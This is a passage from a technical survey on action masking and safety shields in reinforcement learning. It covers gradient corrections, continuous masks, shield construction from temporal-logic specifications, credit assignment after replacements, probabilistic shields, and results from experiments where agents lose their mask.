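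*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking one token at a time gives a different distribution from sampling complete outputs from the original model and discarding the invalid ones. Suppose a model starts with token A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time, and its continuations are valid 10 percent of the time after A and always after B. A grammar mask allows both tokens, so 60 percent of the masked outputs still start with A. If invalid outputs are discarded instead, only 13 percent (0.06/0.46) of the remaining outputs start with A. Reinforcement learning can correct for this difference if the continuations that the mask forces after A earn low rewards, because training then makes A less likely.

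Some systems mask only part of the output. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a model that first names a conversational strategy and then writes a reply. The strategy must come from a fixed set of labels, and the update computes both the old and the new probability over that set. The reply uses the ordinary vocabulary. The update should also include every other change made between the logits and the sample. *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) does this for speech generation, applying the validity constraints and all other sampling adjustments in the update, because ratios computed from the raw model may not match the distribution that produced the speech.

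### Entropy over the allowed actions

When actions are masked, the entropy bonus should use the masked probabilities, so that forbidden actions contribute nothing. The resting-point formula then applies only to the allowed actions. A larger β makes inferior allowed actions more common but causes no violations. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore argue that masking eliminates the trade-off between exploring and avoiding violations.

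If the program mistakenly computes entropy from the unmasked policy, the entropy bonus pushes the logits of forbidden actions towards those of allowed ones. The agent still cannot take forbidden actions while the mask is on, but the updates change parameters that the allowed actions also use.

Masking also makes entropy harder to interpret as a sign of learning. When the number of allowed actions drops from 6 to 2, the maximum entropy falls from 1.79 to 0.69, even if the policy has learned nothing. In a state with only one allowed action, the entropy and the policy gradient are both zero because the policy must choose that action.

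The choice of the large negative number also matters. Huang and Ontañón use −10⁸, but some programs use −∞. Entropy calculations multiply each probability by its logarithm, and 0 × (−∞) is undefined, so a program that uses −∞ has to handle that case separately. In half-precision arithmetic, whose largest finite number is 65,504, −10⁸ also becomes −∞.

### Actions with several components

In μRTS, an action has eight components. The network gives each one its own softmax, so each needs its own mask. The action's log-probability is the sum of the eight components' log-probabilities, and the update has to use all eight masks. The sum includes components that the game ignored, such as the attack target of a harvesting worker. Training therefore also adjusts choices that had no effect, which adds noise.

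Separate masks for each part of an action cannot express every rule. Suppose one worker can move only north and another only east. If the agent chooses the worker and the direction independently, a mask that allows both directions also permits two illegal combinations, and a mask that forbids both prevents either worker from moving. The designer can avoid this by having the agent choose the worker first and computing the direction mask from that choice. The program then has to store the direction mask that applied when the agent acted.

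Huang and Ontañón left six of the eight action components unmasked for simplicity, so their masked agents could still order a worker to harvest from an empty cell. The partial mask was still enough to make a valid harvest order much more likely. If the worker stands next to a single resource on the 24 × 24 map, a uniformly random action orders the harvest with probability 1/576 × 1/6 × 1/4, or about 1 in 14,000. The mask limits the choice of unit to the worker and the base, which raises the probability to 1 in 48.

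### Masks that allow too much, too little or nothing

If a mask misses a forbidden action, the agent has to learn about that action from experience, as it would without a mask. Trying an invalid action usually wastes some steps, but trying an unsafe one may cause the harm that the mask was meant to prevent. If a mask wrongly forbids a useful action, the agent never tries it, so training cannot reveal the mistake.

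The designer might accept that risk deliberately. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used masks to impose human rules of thumb on PPO agents in three industrial problems. In the first, the agent reordered cars in a buffer before painting to reduce color changes. Some masks enforced provably optimal moves, and one enforced a plausible but unproven rule. With the largest buffer, agents with all the masks needed about half as many color changes as agents without any.

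The second problem was to keep a company's electricity use below a limit by switching off the air conditioning at most three times a day. The agent made 96 decisions a day and received a reward of 1 or −1 only at the end. An untrained agent chooses to switch the air conditioning off in about half its decisions, so it uses up all three switch-offs within about six decisions, or an hour and a half. Agents trained without a mask never succeeded after a million training steps. Stappert and colleagues then used a mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast load was above a threshold. With perfect forecasts, the success rate was 0 percent at a threshold of 0.6, 56 percent at 0.8 and 100 percent at 1.0.

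When forecasts are unreliable, the same mask sometimes forbids the action that the agent needs. The load limit was 1.24 and the strictest threshold was 1.2. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a load exactly at the limit has a forecast below 1.2 about 46 percent of the time, and the mask then prevents the agent from switching anything off. With the 1.2 threshold, the success rate at this noise level was 34 percent, twice the rate with a threshold of 1.0. The mask's benefit during training outweighed the harm from its errors.

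In the third problem, managing a stock of goods, the masks raised costs in some settings. A standard rule is to order enough to bring stock plus incoming deliveries up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to this amount, and another allowed only orders at least as large. The rule gets closer to optimal as lost sales become more expensive. When a lost sale cost no more than storing an item for one period, and delivery times were random, the average cost was 3.27 without a mask and 3.56 and 3.79 with the two masks. When a lost sale cost four times as much, both masks reduced costs by 2 to 5 percent. Stappert and colleagues describe training one policy per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

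Masks can also forbid every action. In the paint shop, one mask may require retrieving a car while another requires storing one, which leaves an agent that obeys both with no allowed action. Stappert and colleagues avoid this by ranking the masks and applying the lower-ranked one only when the higher-ranked one forbids nothing. Their stock mask can also forbid every order size. With a target level of 18 and orders limited to within 10 of the recommended amount, even an order of zero is forbidden once stock plus deliveries exceeds 28. An agent that starts below 28 and obeys the mask never exceeds 28, but one that starts with 30 items has no allowed action.

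When a mask forbids every action, the result depends on how the code implements the mask. If every logit is −10⁸, the softmax returns a uniform distribution, so the agent picks a forbidden action at random and the program reports no error. If every logit is −∞, the softmax is undefined and the program usually crashes, which at least makes the problem noticeable. A safer design checks for an empty list of allowed actions and either provides a harmless default action or ends the episode.

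### Continuous actions

A robot's motor command can be any number in a range, so there is no list of logits to overwrite. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces three masks for such continuous actions. All three assume that the allowed actions form a convex set, which has no holes or gaps.

Their ray mask shrinks the full range onto the allowed set, along straight lines from the set's center. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1 and the state allows only 0 to 0.5, with its center at 0.25. A sampled command of 1 becomes 0.5, and −1 becomes 0. Commands that were already allowed also move. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.33. The scaling does not depend on the network's parameters, so the gradient of the log-probability is the same as for the unmasked policy. An update that ignores the mask is therefore correct, as long as it uses the command the agent originally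 sampled.

The generator mask describes the allowed set as a center plus a combination of fixed directions, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. The agent chooses the coefficients, so every choice gives an allowed action. The number of coefficients must be the same in all states because the network's output has a fixed width.

The distributional mask, the direct counterpart of the discrete one, sets the probability density outside the allowed set to zero and rescales the rest. The correct gradient then includes the term −∇log P, where P is now the integral of the unmasked density over the allowed set. This term is too hard to compute for the sets in question, so Stolz and colleagues omit it, which produces the same mismatch as naive masking. They suggest that the omission may explain why agents learned slightly less well with this mask, but also say that the exact gradient might bring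 little practical benefit.

They tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. The tasks were steering around an obstacle, stabilising a drone in two dimensions and in three, and making a two-legged robot walk within a power limit. Another agent used a simpler filter that replaced each forbidden action with a random allowed one. The table gives average returns after training.

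| Task | Share of actions allowed | No mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D drone | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D drone | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

Every mask beat the unmasked agent. On the drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as masking. Stolz and colleagues infer from the first three tasks that masking has an advantage over replacement when the allowed share of actions is not too small. The walking robot task doesn't fit that pattern, since masking did far better than replacement there even though the allowed share was the smallest of any task. More than 92 percent of the robot's possible actions exceeded the power limit, which ended the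 episode, and this explains why the unmasked agent learned almost nothing. An agent trained without the power limit did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost all of its actions exceeded the limit.

The distributional mask was about 170 times slower to train than plain PPO on the walking task, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that experiment. The generator mask took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as long.

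The convexity assumption can also exclude good actions. An agent facing an obstacle might be able to pass safely on either side, but any convex set that contains both routes also contains the collision course between them. A safe mask therefore has to exclude one side, possibly the one with the shorter path.

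## Shielding: computing which actions are safe

A designer can use a game's rules to determine which actions are invalid in each state and mask them. Unsafe actions are harder to identify, because an action can look harmless and still make harm unavoidable later. A shield computes them from a model of the environment, and allows an action only if the agent will still have a way to stay safe afterwards.

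### A harmless move that leads to a crash

Suppose a warehouse robot moves on a grid with two rows and five columns. The upper row, A1 to A5, is floor. The lower row, B1 to B5, is a conveyor belt running east into a shredder at B5. On the belt, the robot can either ride one cell east or step north onto the floor. A wall separates the rows from column 3 onwards, so stepping north works only at B1 and B2. At B3 and B4, the belt carries the robot east whichever action it chooses.

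A mask that checks only one step ahead would forbid only actions that lead straight into the shredder. At B4, every action does, so the mask would forbid them all. The shredder became unavoidable two steps earlier, with the choice to ride from B2 to B3, which the mask would have allowed because it did not lead straight into the shredder.

An algorithm can find this choice by working backwards. It starts with every cell except B5 and repeatedly removes any cell from which every action leads out of the set. This removes B4 and then B3. B2 stays because the robot can step north from it, and B1 stays too. The seven remaining cells are the winning region, the states from which the robot can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a cell in this region, so at B2 it allows only the step north.

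Now suppose the belt occasionally jerks and carries the robot two cells instead of one. Riding from B1 can then end at B2 or B3. The robot can't control which, so riding is safe only if both cells are in the winning region. B3 isn't, so the shield also blocks riding from B1.

### From a specification to a list of actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) automated this calculation for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their method starts from a requirement written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of steps. Here G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Any violation of the requirement must show up after finitely many steps, as with "the tank never overflows". This excludes "the robot eventually delivers the parcel", because however late the parcel is, it might still arrive.

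Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while the outflow is between 0 and 1. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The rule for closing it is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

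which means that if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for two more.

Software translates the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine that reads each step of a run and tracks what is still required, such as how long the valve must stay closed. The designer supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes what the environment can do and omits everything irrelevant to safety. For the tank, it includes the water level and possible flows but not the heater's energy use.

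The two automata together define a game. In each round, an imaginary opponent picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and then the other player picks an action. That player loses if the requirement is ever broken. The algorithm finds the winning region W by removing states from which the opponent can force a loss, as in the conveyor example. If g is the current state of the game and l the latest observation, the shield allows the actions

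{a : next(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where next(g, l, a) is the state of the game after action a.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit. The shield also prevents an open valve from closing until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

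Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks no more than it has to, given the abstraction. If the agent took any blocked action, a violation would be possible in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, whatever the agent did next.

They tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield took at most two seconds to compute in the tasks for which they report a time. The car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. Without a shield, the agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged. However, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the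 agent saw only the screen. A real vehicle would need reliable sensors for these quantities.

### Blocking beforehand or correcting afterwards

A preventive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, and the program applies the list as a mask. A corrective shield lets the agent choose from all actions and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Both keep unsafe actions from reaching the environment, but only the preventive shield stops the agent from sampling them.

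A corrective shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. It also takes less computation than a preventive shield, which has to classify every action in the state, because it checks only the proposed action and needs just one safe replacement. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when computing the whole safe set takes too long, the only feasible replacement is a single safe action from a fail-safe controller.

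The drawback is that replacement changes how often the agent takes each safe action. Suppose the policy gives one unsafe action a probability of 0.5 and three safe actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the probabilities of the executed actions.

| | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Safe action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Random safe replacement | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
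| Replacement always with action 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Masking preserves the policy's relative probabilities for the safe actions. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one makes these probabilities more even, which adds exploration but also makes the agent take poor actions more often. Always substituting the same safe action can make the policy's least likely action the one the agent takes most often.

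Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this distortion by having the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another action only if every action on the list is unsafe.

### Which action gets the credit

After a replacement, the agent has proposed one action and the environment has executed another. The training update needs an action and a reward, and the designer has to decide which action to use. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

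- credit the proposed action with the reward that followed;
- do the same but subtract a penalty for the unsafe proposal;
- credit the executed action with the reward;
- make two updates, one that penalises the proposal and one that credits the executed action.

A state with three actions shows how these differ. Action a is safe and worth 1, action b is safe and worth 0, and action u is unsafe. The shield replaces u with a, and the policy starts uniform. With an accurate baseline, the expected updates to the logits are as follows.

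| Credit rule | u (unsafe) | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, no penalty | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.22 |
| Proposed action, penalty of 1 | −0.11 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Executed action | 0 | +0.22 | −0.22 |

Without a penalty, proposing u has the same consequences as proposing a, so training makes both more likely at the same rate. The agent ends up proposing the unsafe action half the time. The policy gradient is correct for the environment the agent experiences, where u is another name for a. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can therefore include unsafe proposals, which do no harm as long as the shield stays on.

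The result depends on which action the shield substitutes. If it picked at random between a and b, proposing u would be worth 0.5. Once the policy favoured a, the policy's average value would exceed 0.5 and training would make u less likely. A poor replacement therefore acts as a mild penalty for proposing the unsafe action, which the policy has no reason to avoid if the replacement is good.

Crediting the executed action leaves the logit of u unchanged on average, so the agent learns nothing about u. It also trains the policy on actions the policy did not choose. Algorithms that learn from stored experience are designed for such data, but PPO assumes its data comes from its own recent policy.

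An agent penalized for proposing an unsafe action can learn that the action is unsafe without suffering the harm. As with other penalties, the rate of unsafe proposals never reaches zero. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, and they keep the shield on after training.

Convergence proofs for standard learning algorithms still apply to shielded agents under two conditions. The rule for choosing replacements must not change over time, or the effect of proposing an unsafe action would also change. The agent must also observe any part of the shield's state that affects which actions the shield blocks. In the tank example, an agent that sees the water level but not the time since the valve last moved cannot predict which of its proposals the shield will replace.

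### Projection onto the nearest safe command

When actions are continuous, a corrective shield can execute the safe command closest to the proposed one. Formally, it solves

minimise dist(a, â) over â, subject to â being safe in state s,

where a is the proposed command and dist is a measure of distance. This is called projection. It rarely makes sense for discrete actions, because there is no natural distance between, say, attacking and harvesting.

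Suppose commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from 0 to 0.5 are safe. A proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and one of −0.3 becomes 0. If the agent proposes commands uniformly at random, half of the executed commands are exactly 0, a quarter are exactly 0.5, and a quarter lie in between. The agent therefore explores little of the interior of the safe set.

Learning is also difficult when the agent proposes commands outside the safe set. Proposals of 0.6 and 1.0 both become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to reduce its command. A penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed commands provides that incentive.

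A control barrier function is one of two common ways to define the safe set. It measures how far the system is from danger and limits how fast that margin may shrink. If the margin is a robot's distance to a wall and it may shrink by at most half its current value per second, the robot can approach at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 0.2 metres away. Finding such a function can be hard, especially when obstacles move.

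Model predictive control instead searches for a complete plan. The first command must be as close as possible to the agent's proposed action, and the rest must bring the system within a fixed number of steps to a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If the search fails at some step, the system continues with the previous plan, which still leads to the safe region.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

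Krasowski and colleagues tested the three approaches on two control tasks with random disturbances, balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated drone at a fixed point. The drone could move only in a vertical plane, so its state had six variables and its command had two. They trained agents with TD3, SAC and DQN, which learn from stored experience, and with discrete and continuous versions of PPO. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum or 200,000 on the drone. All shields used the same set of safe states.

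No shielded agent violated the safety requirement, but agents without a shield violated it during training on both tasks, even after their performance had levelled off.

The main comparison uses the drone task and averages over all five algorithms, with rewards credited to the proposed action and no penalty. Random replacement earned more reward than masking or projection and changed the agent's actions much less often than projection. The three-action example suggests that this happens because a random safe command is often worse than the one a trained agent would choose, so the agent benefits from proposing safe commands itself. Under projection, the nearest safe command may be almost as good as any, so the agent has less reason to learn to propose safe ones.

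Adding a penalty raised the reward and reduced interventions for both replacement and projection. With the penalty, both did better than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but lowered the reward with replacement. It clearly harmed PPO, as expected.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that a penalty had the opposite effect in the larger of their two grid worlds. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the shortest path, while agents that were penalised or proposed only one action learned a worse route. The drone results are stronger evidence, because this experiment used one small maze and a simple learner, but a penalty evidently doesn't always help.

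Masking's poor result may be due to the mask that Krasowski and colleagues used. It had to approximate the safe commands by a box with the same centre as the full range of commands, which can exclude many safe ones. The more flexible masks of Stolz and colleagues did about as well as random replacement, or better.

### Shields that allow some risk

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation. If the floor is slippery everywhere, the shield may block every action. A probabilistic shield calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation and blocks only those that are too risky.

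Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) define such a shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. For each option t, they compute val(t), the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes t and then always makes the safest choice. The lowest of these values is optval. The shield allows t if

δ · val(t) ≤ optval,

where the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. If the safest option carries a risk of 1 percent and δ is 0.5, the shield allows options with a risk of up to 2 percent. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest options.

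| Risk of the safest option | Limit with δ = 1 | Limit with δ = 0.5 | Limit with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | no limit |

The safest action is always allowed, so the agent never runs out of actions. But the rule can be very strict or very lax. If one action has no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of one in a billion. If the safest action has a risk of 30 percent, the shield may allow an action with a risk of 60 percent.

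The alternative is an absolute limit λ, which allows every option with val(t) ≤ λ. In states where no option meets the limit, the shield falls back to the safest one. The agent can keep acting, but its risk there may be well above λ.

In the conveyor example, suppose the belt jerks 2 percent of the time. Riding from B1 then has a risk of 2 percent, and stepping north has none. An absolute limit of 5 percent allows the ride, but the relative rule blocks it for any δ above zero.

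Either kind of threshold limits the risk of each choice, not the total risk over an episode. The calculation assumes that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, but the shield doesn't require this. A robot that keeps returning to B1 and rides 50 times has a 64 percent chance of ending up in the shredder (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), even though the shield allowed every ride. Könighofer and colleagues mention a stricter definition, in which val(t) is the probability of a violation under the riskiest later choices instead of the safest.

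Which actions a shield allows also depends on how many steps ahead it looks. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so Könighofer and colleagues look only a fixed number of steps ahead. If that number is too small, the agent can reach a state where every option is dangerous. For example, riding from B2 leads to the shredder in three steps, so a shield that looks only two steps ahead would allow it.

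### The MiniGrid experiments of 2026

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present software for building such shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it in two environments based on MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world tasks, and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agents used PPO with a mask that the shield supplied at each step, and the unshielded agents used ordinary PPO.

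In the first environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction of a tile's tilt. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The researchers used absolute risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001. With either limit, the agents reached a high reward early in training and had few violations. Limits above zero permit some violations, so these few violations don't indicate a fault in the shield.

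The unshielded agents also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but they kept falling into the lava throughout training. On this reward scale, an agent that falls in one episode out of ten and otherwise reaches the goal still has an average return of 0.8.

In the second environment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The reward was 1 for the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step, and the risk limit was zero. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agents did not learn to avoid it, so their reward stayed low and the number of catches rose steadily.

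The opponent followed a fixed route, but the shield's model assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the route, though the shield may block moves that would have been safe against this one.

These conditions favoured shielding because the software generated the model from the definition of the environment, so it matched the environment exactly. The experiments show how much a shield helps when its model is right, but they don't test how hard it is to build a correct model of a warehouse or a road.

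### What the guarantee requires

A strict shield guarantees safety only if the agent starts in the winning region and the model includes every transition that can occur. If the designer of the warehouse robot doesn't know that the belt can jerk, the shield will allow riding from B1. The robot may then land on B3, where no action can keep it safe. In the game defined by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield's guarantee no longer covers what happens next.

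The agent may also be unable to observe its exact state. Carr and colleagues track the set of states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of these states. Suppose the belt never jerks, and B1 and B2 look the same through the robot's camera. Riding is safe from B1 but not from B2, so the shield blocks it until an observation rules out B2.

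Updating this set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are, so the same shield works whether the belt jerks once a day or once a minute. Probabilistic shields lack this advantage because an error in the model's probabilities causes an error in the calculated risk.

If the requirement is only to avoid certain states, the model may contain transitions that never happen, as long as it omits none that do. The extra transitions can make the shield stricter but not less safe. Carr and colleagues also consider requirements to reach a goal with probability 1 while avoiding bad states. The model then needs exactly the right set of transitions, because one that doesn't exist could make a dead end look escapable. The agent must also keep trying every allowed action, as a softmax policy does. Even then, there is no limit on how long it may take to reach the goal.

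The experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, on six grid tasks with limited observations. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 of the 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation, compared with none with a shield. Giving an unshielded agent the set of states it might be in as an extra input did not prevent violations, because that set doesn't show where the agent's actions will lead.

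The shield can also help the agent learn the task. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. The benefit was much smaller in a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot. Choosing at random, the agent reached the exit about 1 percent of the time without a shield and 8 percent with one, so it still rarely received a reward to learn from.

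### Conservatism

A shield can block safe actions. At 94 litres, the water-tank shield forbids opening the valve, although the tank would overflow only with maximum inflow and no outflow for three seconds in a row. Simplified models make this worse because they must include every behaviour that the omitted details could produce. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a coarse abstraction can keep the agent from finding its best policy.

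In the escape task, Carr and colleagues' shield blocked some moves that had only a very low probability of causing a collision. An unshielded agent that took those moves rarely collided and earned an average reward similar to the shielded agent's. Whether the shield is too cautious in this task depends on how bad a collision would be, which the reward may not reflect.

Sometimes no action satisfies the requirement. A car cannot rule out every collision, because another driver could ram it even while it is parked, so the winning region for "never collide" would be empty. Krasowski and colleagues explain that designers therefore often use a weaker requirement that does not count unavoidable violations caused by others.

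### Computing cost

Calculating a shield in advance means analysing every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. One robot on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions, while five robots have 10 billion joint positions. Carr and colleagues computed each of their shields within a few minutes, but their tasks were small. Pranger and Könighofer's software stores every state individually, and they say its main limitation is that it works only for small state spaces.

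Continuous systems have similar problems. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, a standard method for computing safe sets, is infeasible with more than four state variables. Their own method handled the drone's six state variables, but one of its steps, a conversion, requires too much computation for larger systems.

Könighofer and colleagues avoid analysing every state by running the analysis while the agent is acting. A service robot travelling along a corridor has no decision to make until the next junction. The shield uses that time to evaluate the options there, accounting for where other robots might have moved by then. It analyses only the junctions the robot approaches, so it can handle large or changing environments. The researchers recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring junctions.

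This method has no upper limit on its computing time, so the robot may arrive before the analysis is finished. It needs something safe to do in the meantime. A robot in a corridor can usually wait, which a car on a motorway cannot do.

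## What happens when the mask or shield is removed

A mask or shield needs information for as long as it runs. A simulator can supply the list of allowed actions at every step, but a physical robot may be unable to obtain it. Shields also take computing time. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), a safety filter for a team of 20 simulated robots took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, and needed the state and intended command of every robot. Carr and colleagues give two more reasons to switch a shield off after training. The shield may be too conservative, and a network that acts without one may be easier to verify formally.

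A correct restriction prevents violations while it is on, whatever the policy would do without it. But in most of the experiments that removed the restriction, training under it had not taught the policy to avoid violations by itself.

### Policies that keep their filter

Several recent methods rely only on keeping the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with a safety filter can reach the same long-run performance as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The filter keeps the agent inside the safe set, so training can optimise for the task alone.

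*FAITH* (2026) divides the work in the same way. PPO trains the task policy on a reward with no safety term, while separate modules learn the filter. The theoretical result assumes a perfect filter, which a learned filter only approximates, so the result is not a guarantee for the deployed system.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that the filter rarely has to override. According to the paper, using the same filter in training and deployment is critical. Training encourages such a policy to avoid overrides that lower its reward, but not to learn how to act without the filter.

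### Why masked training teaches so little

While a mask is on, the logits of forbidden actions have no effect on what the agent does. Two networks that differ only in those logits earn the same return, so training does not favor the one that gives forbidden actions low logits. A network can therefore be optimal with its mask on but choose forbidden actions on almost every step once the mask is removed.

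Suppose an agent on the 24 × 24 μRTS map has two usable cells, its worker and its base, and all 576 cells start with a logit of 0. With the mask on, it learns to pick the worker 99 percent of the time, which requires a gap of 4.6 between the two logits. Expected updates sum to zero over the allowed actions, so the worker's logit rises to 2.3 and the base's falls to −2.3, while the other 574 stay at 0. If the designer removes the mask, the softmax weights are about 10 for the worker, 0.1 for the base and 574 for the unusable cells together, so the agent selects an unusable cell 98 percent of the time. On the 4 × 4 map, with 14 unusable cells, it does so 58 percent of the time.

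In this example, an agent that always took its most probable action would still pick the worker every time. Whether removing a mask looks disastrous or harmless can therefore depend on whether the agent samples its actions.

In a real network, the logits of forbidden actions change during training because states share parameters. The last-layer weights for "descend" are updated only in states where the mask allows the action. Descending is usually a good choice in those states, so training raises its logit. The increase spreads to corridors with similar features where it is forbidden, which is the reverse of valid action suppression.

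Suppose training raises the logit of "descend" by 3 at the staircase and leaves the other logits at 0. If the mask allows six actions there, the agent descends 80 percent of the time. The inner product between the two feature vectors is 0.8, as before, so the logit rises by 2.4 in the corridor. Without a mask, the agent would try to descend on about 21 percent of its steps there, compared with 2.3 percent before training.

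Zabounidis and colleagues observed something similar in Craftax. Early in training, the hybrid network in masked agents assigned "descend" a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 in states where it was invalid, 13 to 21 times the value in an untrained network. The mask prevented the agents from taking the action in those states.

Masked training also produces no data about what follows a forbidden action. This matters little for invalid actions, which mostly do nothing. An unsafe action, however, leads to states the agent has never visited, where neither its policy nor its value estimates have been trained. After one mistake, the agent may therefore be more likely to make another.

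This lack of training can be an advantage when an action is disabled. A masked agent receives no updates that discourage it from using a broken motor, so it's more likely than an unmasked agent to use the motor after a repair. This follows from the zero gradient, but no experiment described here tested it.

### μRTS without the mask

Huang and Ontañón took the harvesting agents they had trained with a mask and evaluated them without it. The set-up was otherwise the same, with at most 200 steps per episode.

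| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Empty cells selected per episode | Units of others selected per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 18 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 8 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 0.5 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.9 |

The agents wasted at least 41 percent of their steps on the smallest map and 83 percent on the 16 × 16 map (the sum of the last two columns). Choosing cells at random would waste 87.5 and 99 percent, so some of what the trained agents learned with the mask carried over. One likely reason is that the base never moves and the worker travels between the base and a nearby resource, so training raises the logits of the same few cells in almost every state. Less might carry over in a game with units all over the map.

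The returns fell much less than the violation counts would lead one to expect, because an invalid selection only wastes a step and the agents could still harvest in the remaining steps. The mask had also covered only two of the eight action components. The agents had chosen action types and directions without a mask throughout training, so removing it did not affect what they had learned about them.

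The agents also took much longer to perform well with the mask removed. With the mask, the average return passed 40 after 9 percent of training on the 4 × 4 map and 11 percent on the 10 × 10 map. With the mask removed, it passed 40 only after 76 and 94 percent of training, and it never did on the two larger maps. Training evidently kept raising the logits of useful cells relative to those of other cells long after the masked agents had solved the task.

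Huang and Ontañón conclude that masked agents can still behave usefully to some extent when the mask is removed. They also conclude that these agents do far better than agents trained with penalties, which is true on the three larger maps but not on the smallest, where agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned the full reward of 40.

Which agents are better also depends on how much harm a violation does. On the 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 maps, penalised agents made almost no invalid selections and earned almost nothing. The formerly masked agents earned 17 to 26 but made well over 100 invalid selections per episode. That many would be acceptable if each wasted a fraction of a second, but if each could injure someone, the penalised agents would be the better choice.

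### Craftax and MiniHack without the true mask

Zabounidis and colleagues found a much larger drop when agents lost the true mask. On Craftax, the returns of masked agents with all three network designs fell from 30 or more to −0.9. On Craftax-Classic, they fell from about 19 or 20 to between −0.8 and −0.9. On MiniHack's Corridor-5, they fell from between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Each figure is an average over four agents, each tested for 10,240 episodes.

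Agents trained without a mask had experienced valid action suppression, but they had not learned to rely on a mask. They therefore performed far better than agents trained with one when no true mask was available.

It's unclear what replaced the true mask. Zabounidis and colleagues list these results under "predicted" masks, but the masked-only agents had no trained classifier to predict one. In the appendix, the researchers attribute the collapse to the missing classifier but don't say what was used instead. The agents may have chosen from the full action list, or the program may have applied the output of an untrained classifier, which could have blocked valid actions too.

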